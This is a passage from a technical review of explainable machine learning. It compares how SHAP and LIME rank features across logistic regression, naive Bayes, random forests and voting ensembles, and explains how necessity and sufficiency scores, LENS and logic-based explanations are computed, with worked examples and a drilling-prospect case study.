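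The rank correlations over all 47 features hide this difference. They ranged from 0.83, between logistic regression and boosted trees, to 0.98, and were this high because most features barely mattered in any of the models. The noise floor also depends on the model. One of the small neural networks scored only 0.38 against retrained copies of itself, lower than the average between different models.

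Thackshanaramana's own figure for trees against logistic regression or other linear models changes from one experiment to the next.

| Experiment | Two tree models | Tree and linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 24 datasets, SHAP | 0.676 | 0.415 |
| Same-split control, 20 datasets, SHAP | 1.000 (identical copies) | 0.369 |
| Comparison of trees, linear models and neural networks, SHAP | 0.717 | 0.525 |
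| Replication on five datasets, LIME | 0.658 | 0.580 |

Thackshanaramana doesn't explain why the correlation between tree and linear models' rankings is 0.525 in the third experiment and 0.415 in the main study. The third experiment uses XGBoost and a forest as the tree models, and logistic and ridge models as the linear ones. It also includes pairs of neural networks, whose rankings had an average correlation of 0.552, so switching between tree and linear models changed the ranking only slightly more than switching between two neural networks.

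### Do interactions explain the gap?

Thackshanaramana's theorem attributes the gap to interactions, which affect a tree model's SHAP values but not a linear model's. Under the theorem, if the true relationship contains any interaction, the rankings from two tree models will be more similar than those from a tree and a linear model, by at least some fixed amount. More data doesn't close the gap, and stronger interactions never reduce it. In the proof, two tree models approach the same function with enough data, so the correlation between their rankings approaches 1. The correlation between a tree model's ranking and a linear model's stays below 1 by an amount proportional to the strength of the interaction.

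A small example shows that the theorem claims too much. Suppose the true score is

3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂

where each feature is −1 or +1, both values are equally common and the features are independent. The best linear fit is 3x₁ + x₂, so its SHAP values have sizes 3 and 1. A tree model can learn the full formula. SHAP divides the interaction equally between the features, which gives the first feature a size of 2.75 or 3.25 and the second a size of 0.75 or 1.25. The first feature ranks first in both models for every case. There is an interaction, but no gap.

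If the interaction's coefficient were 3 instead of 0.5, the ranking would change for one of the four combinations. At x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, the tree model's SHAP values would be +1.5 and −2.5, so the second feature would rank first. Interactions can therefore make the rankings differ, but only if they are large relative to the differences between the features' own effects.

The proof wrongly treats a change in an attribution's sign as a change in rank. The argument that two tree models end up with the same ranking also has a gap. As the data grow, the attributions of irrelevant features shrink towards zero, but their order can stay random, so the correlation between the two rankings needn't approach 1.

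The empirical support for the theorem is also indirect. Thackshanaramana shows that models agree less on datasets with more features. On a dataset with four features, 12.3% of pairs fall below 0.5, compared with 61.4% on the one with 856. Benymon's results show that agreement can fall without any extra interactions. Adding 17 columns of lifestyle data with randomly shuffled values lowered the average correlation between models from 0.873 to 0.776, but over the 19 original columns alone it was still 0.863. The extra columns had little effect on the predictions, so their order was mostly noise.

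Adding boosted trees with only one split each would directly test whether interactions cause the gap. These trees can't represent interactions, but they can represent steps and curves. If interactions are the cause, their rankings should be much closer to logistic regression's than those of deeper trees are. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be curvature, the coding of categories or the way each model handles correlated features. Near-duplicate columns can reorder features even in purely linear models, as the example with two income columns showed.

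### Data on which the models agree

In Benymon's study, logistic regression and four kinds of tree ensemble ranked features similarly. The average rank correlation was 0.873, including the pairs with logistic regression, and the Jaccard index of the top ten features was 0.821, compared with 0.365 by chance. With the 19 basic columns, the classifiers' areas under the ROC curve on held-out data were between 0.804 and 0.810.

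One likely reason is that a single feature dominated. Age alone gave a score of 0.775 to 0.780, almost as good as the full feature set. Another is that Benymon averaged attributions over 300 people, which can hide disagreement about individuals. The results therefore don't contradict Thackshanaramana's case-by-case figures, but they show that switching classifier families doesn't always change the overall feature ranking.

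In *Explainable Machine Learning for Diabetes Prediction*, Hussain (2026) also found that eight classifiers trained on 100,000 patient records consistently relied on the same four features: long-term blood sugar (HbA1c), current blood glucose, body mass index and age. Doctors use the first two to diagnose diabetes, so any accurate classifier would probably rank them near the top.

Salih and colleagues' airline data have no such dominant feature. They trained four models on 500 passengers and 22 features to predict satisfaction, and published each model's full SHAP ranking. The correlation calculated from those rankings is 0.59 between LightGBM and a single decision tree, 0.51 between the decision tree and logistic regression, and 0.38 between LightGBM and logistic regression. The two tree models have the same top five features, three of which are also in logistic regression's top five. This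 fits Thackshanaramana's pattern, although LightGBM was also more accurate than logistic regression (91% against 85%).

The solar-panel study found a similar pattern. One voltage reading ranked first for XGBoost, a random forest, a decision tree and a support vector machine, but fifth for logistic regression, which relied mainly on rolling averages of power and current. Logistic regression's accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of any other model. For k-nearest neighbours, the voltage reading ranked third, behind a feature that nearly duplicated it, so part of the apparent disagreement came from redundant features.

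### Is it good that LIME rankings agree more?

When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078, almost entirely because trees and logistic regression agreed more. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because none of the five datasets has more than 20 features and the paper gives no separate SHAP results for them. LIME also uses the same procedure and, by default, the same output scale for every model, which removes the mismatches that affected SHAP.

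Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, compared LIME and SHAP on the same models. They trained 85 models from six families to predict Californian house prices and the quality of red wines. For each task, they kept the models whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, a group of similarly accurate models called a Rashomon set. This left 16 boosted models for the houses, and 27 forests and boosted models for the wines. No linear model qualified, so the study can't show how much rankings differ between tree-based and linear models.

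| Pairs of models with different top features | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Houses (8 features) | 10% | 3% |
| Wines (11 features) | 12% | under 0.1% |

LIME may be more stable because it finds what accurate models have in common. Spieker and colleagues have some evidence for this. They shifted each feature by the same amount and measured how far the prediction moved. The rank correlation between these changes and the sizes of the attributions was higher for LIME (0.71 for houses and 0.31 for wines) than for SHAP (0.63 and 0.29).

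They also checked, for pairs of models with different top features under SHAP, whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. The check failed for 76% of the pairs for houses and 66% for wines. If sensitivity were unrelated to the rankings, about 75% would fail. Spieker and colleagues suggest that such differences are often artefacts of the explainer.

This evidence favours LIME by design, though, because shifting every feature by the same amount measures slopes. LIME also measures slopes when it doesn't bin features, but SHAP measures contributions, so it can fail this test and still describe the model correctly.

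The other interpretation is that LIME's linear fit smooths away real differences. Salih and colleagues noticed that LIME gave features similar effect sizes in four different models, and attributed this to the linear fit. The default settings make such smoothing likely. Without binning, LIME samples around each column's average, so the centre of its weighted sample lies only

1 / (1 + 0.5625d)

of the way from the average to the case, where d is the number of features. This is 31% of the way for four features and 14% for 11. LIME then mostly describes how the model behaves near the average case.

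Suppose model A computes x₁ + 0.8x₂ and model B computes x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₁x₂. Both also receive nine features that have no effect. All features are standardised, independent and normally distributed, and the case to explain has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

| | Model A: x₁ | Model A: x₂ | Model B: x₁ | Model B: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual slope at the case | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| SHAP | +1.0 | −0.8 | +0.7 | −1.1 |
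| LIME without binning | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

LIME ranks x₁ first for both models, but near this case, model B is more than three times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. LIME's ranking for model B is therefore wrong, and the difference between SHAP's rankings reflects a real difference between the models.

Despite its smoothing, LIME identified features that the models used, though SHAP did slightly better. Balfaqih and Arief replaced each model's top five features with their averages and measured the change in its predicted probabilities. The average change was 18.3 percentage points for SHAP's top five, 16.3 for LIME's and 4.7 for five random features.

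Spieker and colleagues leave open which interpretation is right, and warn against concluding from LIME's agreement that the models work alike. Neither greater agreement nor a perfect noise floor is a merit in itself. One way to find out which interpretation is right is to rerun LIME with narrower kernels and check both the fit and the noise floor. If the models still have the same top feature once the fit is good, the agreement is probably real. If their top features differ by more than the noise floor, the wide kernel was hiding a difference.

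### Naive Bayes and voting ensembles

Thackshanaramana, Benymon, Hussain, and Balfaqih and Arief all left out naive Bayes and voting ensembles. Of the researchers discussed here, only Chowdhury and colleagues, who studied drilling prospects, explained all four classifiers introduced at the start. When their models used seven features, SHAP ranked one feature in the top five for 95 of 101 test prospects with naive Bayes, but for only 25 with the random forest. Random rankings would put it there about 72 times. The difference is large, but it comes from one feature in one dataset.

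Other studies that include naive Bayes don't compare its rankings with those of other classifiers. *Explainable Multi-class Classification of the CAMH COVID-19 Mental Health Data* (Hu and Sokolova, 2021) applied LIME to six classifiers that predicted which of six survey rounds a respondent had taken part in. It reported the top five features only for the two most accurate models, the random forest and boosted trees. Naive Bayes was clearly overconfident, since it gave its predicted class an average probability of 90% but was right 52% of the time. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues explained naive Bayes on 20 datasets, but they compared each explanation only with the model's own log-odds terms.

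Theory gives no clear prediction for naive Bayes either. Like logistic regression, it has no interactions on the log-odds scale, so Thackshanaramana's theorem suggests similar rankings. But its curved terms and double counting of correlated features could make the rankings very different.

The lack of data matters less for a soft-voting ensemble, because one can calculate its SHAP ranking from its members' SHAP values. This doesn't work for hard voting, and none of these studies measures how far a hard-voting ensemble's rankings differ from those of its members.

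## How to compute necessity and sufficiency scores

Testing whether the top-ranked features are necessary or sufficient for a prediction requires changing their values and rerunning the classifier. The scores depend heavily on the replacement values tried and the cases counted.

### But-for causes and two probabilities

A feature value is a but-for cause of a prediction if changing that value alone causes a flip, meaning that the classifier predicts another class. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, turn this idea into two probabilities. For a feature j with value v and a prediction y*, they are

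α = Pr(changing xⱼ flips the prediction | xⱼ = v, y = y*)

β = Pr(y = y* | xⱼ ← v)

The first probability measures necessity and the second measures sufficiency. The arrow means that the feature is set to v, whatever its value was before. Both probabilities would equal 1 in an ideal explanation, but this is rare with real models.

Both probabilities are calculated over a chosen set of feature-value combinations, called contexts. The methods below use different contexts, so their scores differ.

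Taken literally, the definition of β also counts cases that were already in class y*. If a lender's classifier approves 90% of applicants, a feature that has no effect on its output has a β of 0.9 for approval. The sufficiency score avoids this by counting only cases from the other class, so such a feature scores 0.

### Searching for counterfactuals

In this literature, a counterfactual is an altered copy of a case that the classifier puts in another class. Programs such as DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations) search for several copies that stay close to the case but differ from one another. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues compute both scores with such a search:

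- **Necessity:** The program may change only the chosen feature. The score is the number of distinct counterfactuals it finds, divided by the number requested.
- **Sufficiency:** The program may change everything except the chosen feature. The score is the share of requested counterfactuals it finds with all features free, minus the share it finds with this feature fixed.

The number of counterfactuals requested affects both scores. Requesting eight limits a binary feature's necessity to at most 1/8, even if changing the feature always flips the prediction, because the feature has only one other value. If only one is requested, a single successful search lowers a case's sufficiency to 0, however unusual the combination it finds.

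A failed search for counterfactuals also raises the measured sufficiency. This happened on a set of loan records, where an older search method often couldn't find several distinct counterfactuals with the top feature fixed. Chowdhury and colleagues expect more failed searches in tables with many columns, where searching takes a lot of computation and the data are too sparse to provide many realistic alternatives.

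### Counting flips directly

Chowdhury and colleagues therefore skip the search. They change the feature, run the classifier and count how many predictions flip. The procedure below follows theirs but adds step 6.

1. Choose N cases to explain and record the class that the classifier predicts for each, which may differ from the true answer.
2. Choose the feature. To score a column, use the same feature for every case. To score a place in a ranking, such as first place under SHAP, use whichever feature holds that place for each case.
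3. For each case, draw n replacement values that differ from the case's own value.
4. Insert each replacement, leave the other features alone and run the classifier. The necessity score is the share of replacements that cause a flip.
5. For sufficiency, take R reference cases. For each reference, collect the cases that the classifier puts in the other class.
6. Drop the cases that already have the reference's value for this feature, which leaves K cases.
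7. Set the feature to the reference's value in those K cases and run the classifier. The sufficiency score is the share that move to the reference's class.

As formulas, the two scores are

Necessity = 1/(nN) × Σᵢ Σₘ 1[ f(xᵢ with xⱼ ← uᵢₘ) ≠ f(xᵢ) ]

Sufficiency = 1/(KR) × Σᵣ Σₖ 1[ f(xₖ with xⱼ ← rⱼ) = f(r) ]

Here f is the predicted class, uᵢₘ is the m-th replacement value for case i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If K differs between references, compute the share for each reference, then average the shares.

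With 100 cases and 100 replacements each, computing necessity takes 10,000 predictions per feature, which is quick for all four classifiers. The scores depend only on the predicted class, so they are the same in log-odds and probabilities. This removes one of the mismatches that can distort a comparison of SHAP rankings.

The choice of replacement values often matters most. In the prospect data, experts scored many attributes from 1 to 5. Suppose a prospect has a 5 and its prediction flips only at 1 or 2. Trying the other four values equally often gives a necessity of 0.5. If only 20% of the prospects without a 5 have a 1 or 2, drawing replacements from those prospects gives 0.2, which reflects how often each value occurs in the data. For a feature with few distinct values, one can try them all and weight them by frequency, which removes sampling noise. For a continuous feature, small changes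 around the case's own value show only whether a threshold is nearby, so replacements should normally come from the whole training column.

The reference cases should be held-out rows. Each class needs its own sufficiency score, because knowing that a value is sufficient for refusal doesn't tell you what is sufficient for approval. Step 6 matters mainly for features with few values. Chowdhury and colleagues' formula keeps the cases that already have the reference's value, and these lower the score because their predictions can't change.

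Adding cases usually reduces the standard error of the score more than adding replacements per case. If a feature is fully necessary in half of the cases and not at all necessary in the rest, the standard error with 100 cases is 0.05, no matter how many replacements each case gets. All classifiers should receive the same replacements, so that chance affects them equally.

### Sampling within a neighbourhood

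Measuring necessity at a single case doesn't show whether it holds for similar cases, and averaging over all cases mixes very different ones. Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, instead use cases similar to the one being explained. They create artificial cases by swapping in values from the training data, then keep those close to the explained case by Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of each column and for correlations between columns.

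For necessity, they count only neighbours that share the explained case's class and its value for the feature. They replace that value with others from the training data, and the altered neighbours must still be within the neighbourhood. For sufficiency, they count neighbours in the other class with a different value for the feature, and change that value to the explained case's.

A small neighbourhood lowers the necessity score because it excludes the large changes most likely to flip the prediction. It may also contain no cases from the other class, which leaves sufficiency undefined. Studies should therefore report the distance limit and the number of neighbours used for each score.

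### A worked example

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a model of three binary features that says yes when

0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c ≥ 0.5

The model outputs yes only if a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. Of the eight possible inputs, (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) get a yes. The case to explain is (1,1,1).

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all-zero baseline | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
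| Necessity at (1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Necessity, averaged over "yes" cases where the feature is 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sufficiency, "no" cases where the feature was 0 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sufficiency, all "no" cases | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Sufficiency, "no" cases where the feature was 0, at most two changes from (1,1,1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

SHAP assigns 2/3 to feature a because adding it changes the prediction to yes in four of the six possible orders, while adding b or c does so in one order each.

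For necessity, changing a gives (0,1,1), which is a no. Changing b gives (1,0,1), still a yes, because c can take b's place.

For sufficiency, a is 0 in four "no" cases, and setting it to 1 changes all of them to "yes" except (0,0,0). b is 0 in three "no" cases: (0,0,0), (0,0,1) and (1,0,0). Setting it to 1 changes only (1,0,0) to "yes".

Feature a ranks first in every row, but the values in different rows are not comparable. SHAP gives b a positive attribution because b matters when c is absent, but b's necessity at (1,1,1) is 0 because c is present. If we allowed only one change from (1,1,1), the only "no" case left would be (0,1,1), and b and c would have no sufficiency score.

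The counterfactual search gives different scores again. Requesting one counterfactual gives a sufficiency of 0 for all three features, because each can stay at 1 while the others change the answer to no. Requesting four gives scores of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2 if the search finds every counterfactual that exists.

### When no single feature is necessary

Now suppose the model outputs yes when at least two of the three features are 1. At (1,1,1), changing any one feature leaves the other two at 1, so each feature has a necessity of 0. Changing any two features changes the output to no, so each pair has a necessity of 1. Each single feature has a sufficiency of 2/3, and each pair has a sufficiency of 1. SHAP gives each feature 1/3.

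Someone who tested only single features would conclude that nothing in this case was necessary for the yes. The same problem arises with near-duplicate columns. For example, an applicant's log-odds of default might be +0.8, with two copies of income contributing 0.5 each. Replacing one copy with an average value lowers the log-odds to +0.3, and the lender still refuses. Replacing both lowers them to −0.2, and the lender approves. Necessity tests therefore need to cover sets of features as well as single ones.

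Testing a set of features requires two more decisions. The first is whether every feature in the set must change. In the majority model, the pair a and b has three alternatives to (1,1), and only (0,0) causes a flip. The pair's necessity is therefore 1 if both features must change and 1/3 if changing only one also counts. The second decision is the baseline. Changing ten features usually causes more flips than changing one, so a fair baseline for the top three features is random sets of three.

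### LENS: finding the smallest sufficient sets

A table with 35 features has 595 pairs and 6,545 triples of features. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) automates the search with an algorithm named LENS. The user supplies the classifier, a distribution of cases, a list of candidate sets and an order of preference, such as smaller sets before the larger sets that contain them. LENS then takes four steps.

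1. It sorts the candidate sets from most to least preferred.
2. It skips any set if it has already accepted a preferable version, such as a smaller set contained in it.
3. It estimates how often the classifier predicts the original class when the set has the explained case's values, and accepts the set if this share reaches a threshold.
4. It reports what share of all the cases in the original class contain at least one accepted set.

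If all eight inputs of the 0.4/0.1/0.1 model are equally likely, the model outputs yes for 3/4 of the inputs in which a is 1. With a threshold of 0.7, LENS returns a alone. With a threshold of 0.9, it returns two sets, a with b and a with c.

Watson and colleagues call the share in step 4 necessity, but it differs from the necessity score defined above. Two of the three "yes" inputs have b at 1, so they would give b a necessity of 2/3. The flip score instead measures whether a particular yes depends on b, and changing b at (1,1,1) doesn't cause a flip. They treat a flip as a form of sufficiency, since the new value is sufficient for the other class. Both usages make sense, but researchers have to say which one they follow.

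They also connect sufficiency to SHAP. If the model's output is a class coded as 0 or 1, the sufficiency of a set of features is the average output when those features are known. A feature's SHAP value is then how much sufficiency it adds, on average, to the sets it joins. This average doesn't show how sufficient any particular combination is, so the three features with the largest SHAP values may not form the most sufficient set of three.

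Anchors is an older alternative to LENS that returns one if-then rule meant to be sufficient for the prediction. For 100 German Credit applicants and a target of 0.9, the Anchors rule fell short of the target in 14% of cases, and the LENS sets never did. However, LENS goes through all the candidate sets, and 35 features form about 34 billion of them. In practice, one has to limit the size of the sets or group the columns first.

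### A scale between sufficiency and necessity

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, use average predictions instead of flips. A set is sufficient if knowing only its values gives nearly the original prediction on average. It is necessary if treating its values as unknown brings the prediction back close to the base value. The user chooses a weight w between 0 and 1, and the best set of a given maximum size is the one that minimises

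w × |original prediction − prediction with only the set known| + (1 − w) × |prediction with the set unknown − base value|

For the lender's forest, the original prediction was 53% and the base value was 30%. Among sets of at most two features, only two are ever the best.

| Set | Only this set known | Distance from 53% | This set unknown | Distance from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, debt share | 60% | 7 | 23% | 7 |
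| Late payments, years in job | 38% | 15 | 29% | 1 |

If w is above 3/7, the best set is late payments and the debt share. Below 3/7, it is late payments and years in the job. This is odd, because years in the job counted slightly in the applicant's favour. It is included because removing late payments alone takes the prediction to 27%, and removing years in the job as well raises it to 29%, which is closer to the average. This necessity score increases when removing a feature brings the prediction closer to the average, whether or not the refusal depended on that feature.

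Sufficient and necessary sets often overlap, and Bharti and colleagues prove that they must under certain conditions. Suppose a sufficient set, and every larger set that contains it, brings the prediction within ε of the original. If a necessary set shared no feature with the sufficient set, removing it would leave the sufficient set in place, so the prediction would stay within ε of the original. But removing a necessary set also brings the prediction within ε of the base value. Both are impossible together if the original prediction and the base value are more than 2ε apart.

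The 2024 preprint of the paper describes a random forest trained on ten features to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000. In tests on 100 people, the best set of at most three features kept changing as the weight gradually moved from necessity to sufficiency. So there may be no single correct top three, even for one model and one person.

### Exact answers from logic

Shares and averages depend on which cases one samples. Logic-based methods avoid sampling by proving statements about every possible input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can flip the prediction if they change. Both sets are minimal, meaning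 that no feature can be dropped without losing that property.

In the 0.4/0.1/0.1 model, the abductive explanations of (1,1,1) are {a, b} and {a, c}, and the contrastive ones are {a} and {b, c}. Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. This holds in general, so software can derive one complete list from the other.

One can find an abductive explanation by fixing all the features and then freeing them one at a time, fixing a feature again if the prediction is no longer guaranteed without it. This takes one check per feature, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). The difficulty of each check depends on the classifier.

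For **logistic regression and naive Bayes**, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding one explanation takes little more time than sorting the features. The log-odds are a sum of one-feature terms, so one can calculate how far each feature could lower the total on its own. In the example, the score of 0.6 is 0.1 above the threshold, a could lower it by 0.4, and b and c by 0.1 each. One can free b or c but not both, so {a, b} is an explanation. With continuous features, one must first set limits on their values, because an unlimited income could outweigh everything else.

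**Random forests** need a solver for logical formulas. The encoding in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* assumes that the trees vote, so its guarantees may not hold for scikit-learn's forests, which average the trees' predicted probabilities. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) notes that listing a forest's explanations is computationally demanding.

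Létoffé and colleagues use exact explanations to criticize Shapley rankings, with an example that has two binary features. The model returns 1 if the first feature is 1. Otherwise it returns 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. For the case (1,1), the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, so changing only the second has no effect. Yet if all four inputs are equally likely, SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second 0.25. The first feature raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 when it is added first and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 when it is added second, so the two effects cancel out.

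The example works only if the model can give a higher output than the one being explained. If SHAP explains a class coded as 0 or 1, a feature that alone guarantees a yes can only raise the average output, so its SHAP value is positive. If SHAP explains probabilities, the effects can cancel again. Suppose a classifier gives a 60% chance of yes whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the chance is 70% if the second is 1 and 30% if it is 0. For (1,1), both features have a sufficiency score of 1, but SHAP gives the first feature 0 and the second 5 percentage points.

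*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces such results to SHAP's averages, which include parts of the feature space that have nothing to do with the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also reports misleading relative importance in initial experiments on publicly available classifiers. These results show that a low SHAP rank can't prove a feature irrelevant to the decision. They aren't evidence of a miscalculation, because SHAP divides up a prediction's distance from the average, which is a different task from finding what guarantees a class.

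Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, propose an importance score that also works when no single feature is necessary. In their example with three features, changing one feature alone never flips the prediction. Changing the first and second together can flip it in one way, the first and third in four, and the second and third in two. The version based on Shapley values divides each pair's flips equally between its two features, which gives the features 2.5, 1.5 and 3 of the seven flips. The third feature therefore ranks first, although all three have a necessity score of 0. For a single decision tree, the calculation takes polynomial time.

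A single unusual combination of feature values can break an exact guarantee, so explanations can include too many features to be useful. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) names size as one of the most visible limitations of formal methods. For decision trees and naive Bayes, it requires the guarantee to hold only with high probability, which is similar to the threshold in LENS.

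In a study of the four classifiers, the exact method is most useful as a check on logistic regression and naive Bayes. If an abductive explanation contains only two features, changing any combination of the other features within the chosen limits should not flip the prediction. If the direct test does produce a flip, there is a mistake, such as a replacement value outside those limits.

### Impossible cases and correlated features

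Changing one value can create an off-distribution point, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The training data contains no one like that, so the classifier's prediction may be arbitrary, and different classifiers extrapolate differently. A forest's output stays flat beyond its last threshold, whereas the squared terms of naive Bayes keep growing. Some flips may therefore reflect only how a model behaves on inputs unlike any real applicant.

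One remedy is to discard altered cases that are farther from their nearest training row than 99% of real held-out rows are from theirs. The report should include the share discarded and the scores before and after filtering. If the filter removes most of a feature's replacements, that feature's necessity score describes only small changes.

Correlated features cause many of these impossible cases, and they also hide necessity, as the two income columns showed. It helps to treat closely related columns as one group and take all their replacement values from a single real row, which keeps the combination within the group realistic. Another option is to draw replacements only from rows that resemble the case in its other features. This produces fewer impossible cases but restricts the changes to what the other features make likely.

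Neither remedy shows what would happen if a person changed one feature, because that change can cause others. Watson and colleagues illustrate this with a refused German Credit applicant aged 23. When they let features vary independently, the smallest change that could alter the prediction was to the applicant's job or checking account. When they passed the effects of each change through an assumed causal diagram, turning 24 was enough, because age also affected other features. The result depends on the accuracy of the diagram, and few studies have a well-supported one.

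### Cases far from the decision boundary

Whether a decision flips depends on both the feature and how close the case is to the threshold. Removing the late payments lowers our applicant's probability of default from 53% to 27%, so the lender would approve. If another applicant started at 80%, the same 26-point drop would leave them at 54%. The lender would still refuse, so the late payments would have a necessity of 0 for that replacement.

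Average scores are therefore hard to compare between classifiers if one puts more cases near the threshold. Its features will all look more necessary, even if they move predictions no further than the other classifier's features do. Sufficiency has the same problem, since it depends on how close the cases in the other class are to the threshold.

The simplest remedy is to report the scores separately for bands of predicted probability, such as 50% to 60% and above 90%, and to compare features within the same band. Reporting the average change in probability next to the share of flips also helps. In the example, both applicants' predicted probabilities fall by 26 percentage points, so the late payments affect the two predictions equally and only the starting points differ.

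### Scores near zero in tables with many features

When a classifier's prediction depends a little on each of dozens of columns, changing one column rarely flips it. Most necessity scores are then close to zero, and their order is mostly noise. Even a score of zero from 100 independent cases is compatible with a true flip rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If the score comes from 100 replacements for one case, the 3% limit applies only to that case.

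Features with overlapping confidence intervals should count as tied. Testing more cases narrows the intervals, but if the features have little effect on their own, it is better to test larger units. Watson and colleagues reduced their emails to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line, and treated each part as one feature. In a loan table, the units could be payment history, debts, income and employment. Testing nested sets (the top feature, the top two and so on) also shows how many features have to change together before the prediction flips.

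## What necessity and sufficiency tests of LIME and SHAP have found

The features that LIME and SHAP rank highest tend to be more necessary than lower-ranked ones, with clear exceptions. Changing the top feature alone often doesn't change the prediction. The evidence comes mainly from three studies that used different data and scores, and only Chowdhury and colleagues tested all four classifiers.

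### The drilling prospects

Chowdhury and colleagues predicted whether a well had succeeded from 35 expert-rated attributes of direct hydrocarbon indicators, the seismic patterns that companies look for before drilling for oil or gas. The ratings run from 1 (very unlikely to mean oil or gas) to 5 (almost certain). A consortium founded by the firm Rose and Associates collects them for prospects that companies have already drilled.

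They split the data 70:30. The published accuracies are consistent with 234 training prospects and 101 test prospects. With 101 test prospects, accuracies of 73% to 75% mean 74 to 76 correct predictions, so the best classifier predicted only two more prospects correctly than the worst.

The researchers also retrained each classifier on only the seven high-level features, which include an initial and a calibrated estimate of the probability of success, an overall index of the hydrocarbon indicators, and three scores for data quality. Logistic regression then classified 72 test prospects correctly, naive Bayes 75, the forest 73 and the ensemble 75. No classifier lost more than three correct predictions without the low-level features, so the seven high-level features contain most of the useful information in the low-level ones.

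Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) proposed the scoring method in an earlier workshop paper, *Explaining Explainers*, for sparse tables with many columns. The later study used it to test the hypothesis that, in a robust explanation, the first feature should be both the most necessary and the most sufficient, and both scores should fall with rank. This standard is demanding because a feature can be necessary without being sufficient, as late payments were for the refusal in the loan case. If the most necessary and most sufficient features are different, no ranking can put both first.

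### How often the same feature came first

The study's appendix lists how often each high-level feature ranked first or in the top two, three or five, and feature 4 dominates these counts.

| Prospects with feature 4 in first place (of 101) | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | Random forest | Voting ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all features | 49 | 48 | 25 | 60 |
| SHAP, all features | 56 | 71 | 55 | 76 |
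| LIME, seven features | 100 | 69 | 100 | 83 |
| SHAP, seven features | 90 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

A random ranking of 35 features would put feature 4 first about three times. With all features, feature 4 came first more often than any other high-level feature in every combination except LIME on the forest, where feature 3 came first for 48 prospects.

These counts give only a minimum for how often two classifiers disagreed on the top feature, because they don't show which prospects had feature 4 first. For example, SHAP ranked feature 2 or 3 first for 39 prospects with the forest but for none with logistic regression, so the two models' top features differed for at least those 39. Counting the other features in the same way raises the minimum to 40.

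| Fewest prospects (of 101) with different top features | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 20 | 31 |
| Logistic regression and forest | 73 | 40 |
| Logistic regression and ensemble | 48 | 34 |
| Naive Bayes and forest | 56 | 28 |
| Naive Bayes and ensemble | 29 | 8 |
| Forest and ensemble | 52 | 28 |

The top feature therefore changed with the classifier for a large share of prospects, although all the classifiers were about equally accurate. It also changed with the explanation method, as LIME and SHAP had different top features for at least 34 prospects on the forest, 25 on naive Bayes, 23 on the ensemble and 7 on logistic regression.

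Some of this is probably noise, and the study reports no noise floor to compare it against. Naive Bayes has five sevenths of the ensemble's weight, yet LIME ranked different features first for the two on at least 29 prospects, which is a warning sign. In Patel's experiment with age ranges, LIME's attributions sometimes changed no more than they did in a rerun.

In LIME's rankings for logistic regression, feature 4 came first for 49 prospects but second or third for only one more. Quartile binning, LIME's default, could explain this, but the paper doesn't report LIME's settings, so this is only a guess. For a linear model, a binned coefficient is about four times as large in the outer quartiles as in the inner ones, and half of the prospects lie in the outer quartiles. SHAP's counts rise more gradually, from 56 in first place to 67 in the top two and 84 in the top five, as expected if contributions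 grow steadily with distance from the average.

With logistic regression, low-level features ranked first for all the remaining prospects (52 under LIME and 45 under SHAP). But when the researchers dropped all the low-level features and retrained the model, it lost only two correct predictions. A top rank shows that the model uses a feature, but another model may do nearly as well without it.

### When the second feature is more necessary than the first

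The necessity hypothesis failed for naive Bayes and the ensemble, where the second-ranked feature had a higher average necessity score than the first under both LIME and SHAP. LIME did best on the forest, while the hypothesis held for SHAP on both logistic regression and the forest. On sufficiency, Chowdhury and colleagues judged SHAP quite robust for all four classifiers but gave no such verdict on LIME.

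*A Counterfactual Analysis of Interpretations in High Dimensional DHI Data* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2023), an earlier slide deck on the same project, suggests a reason for the failures. It lists how often features 3 and 4 held each rank, and its counts for first and second place match those for naive Bayes in the later paper. Feature 4 was usually first, and feature 3 was the most common feature in second place. If feature 3 is more necessary than feature 4, second place would get a higher necessity score than first.

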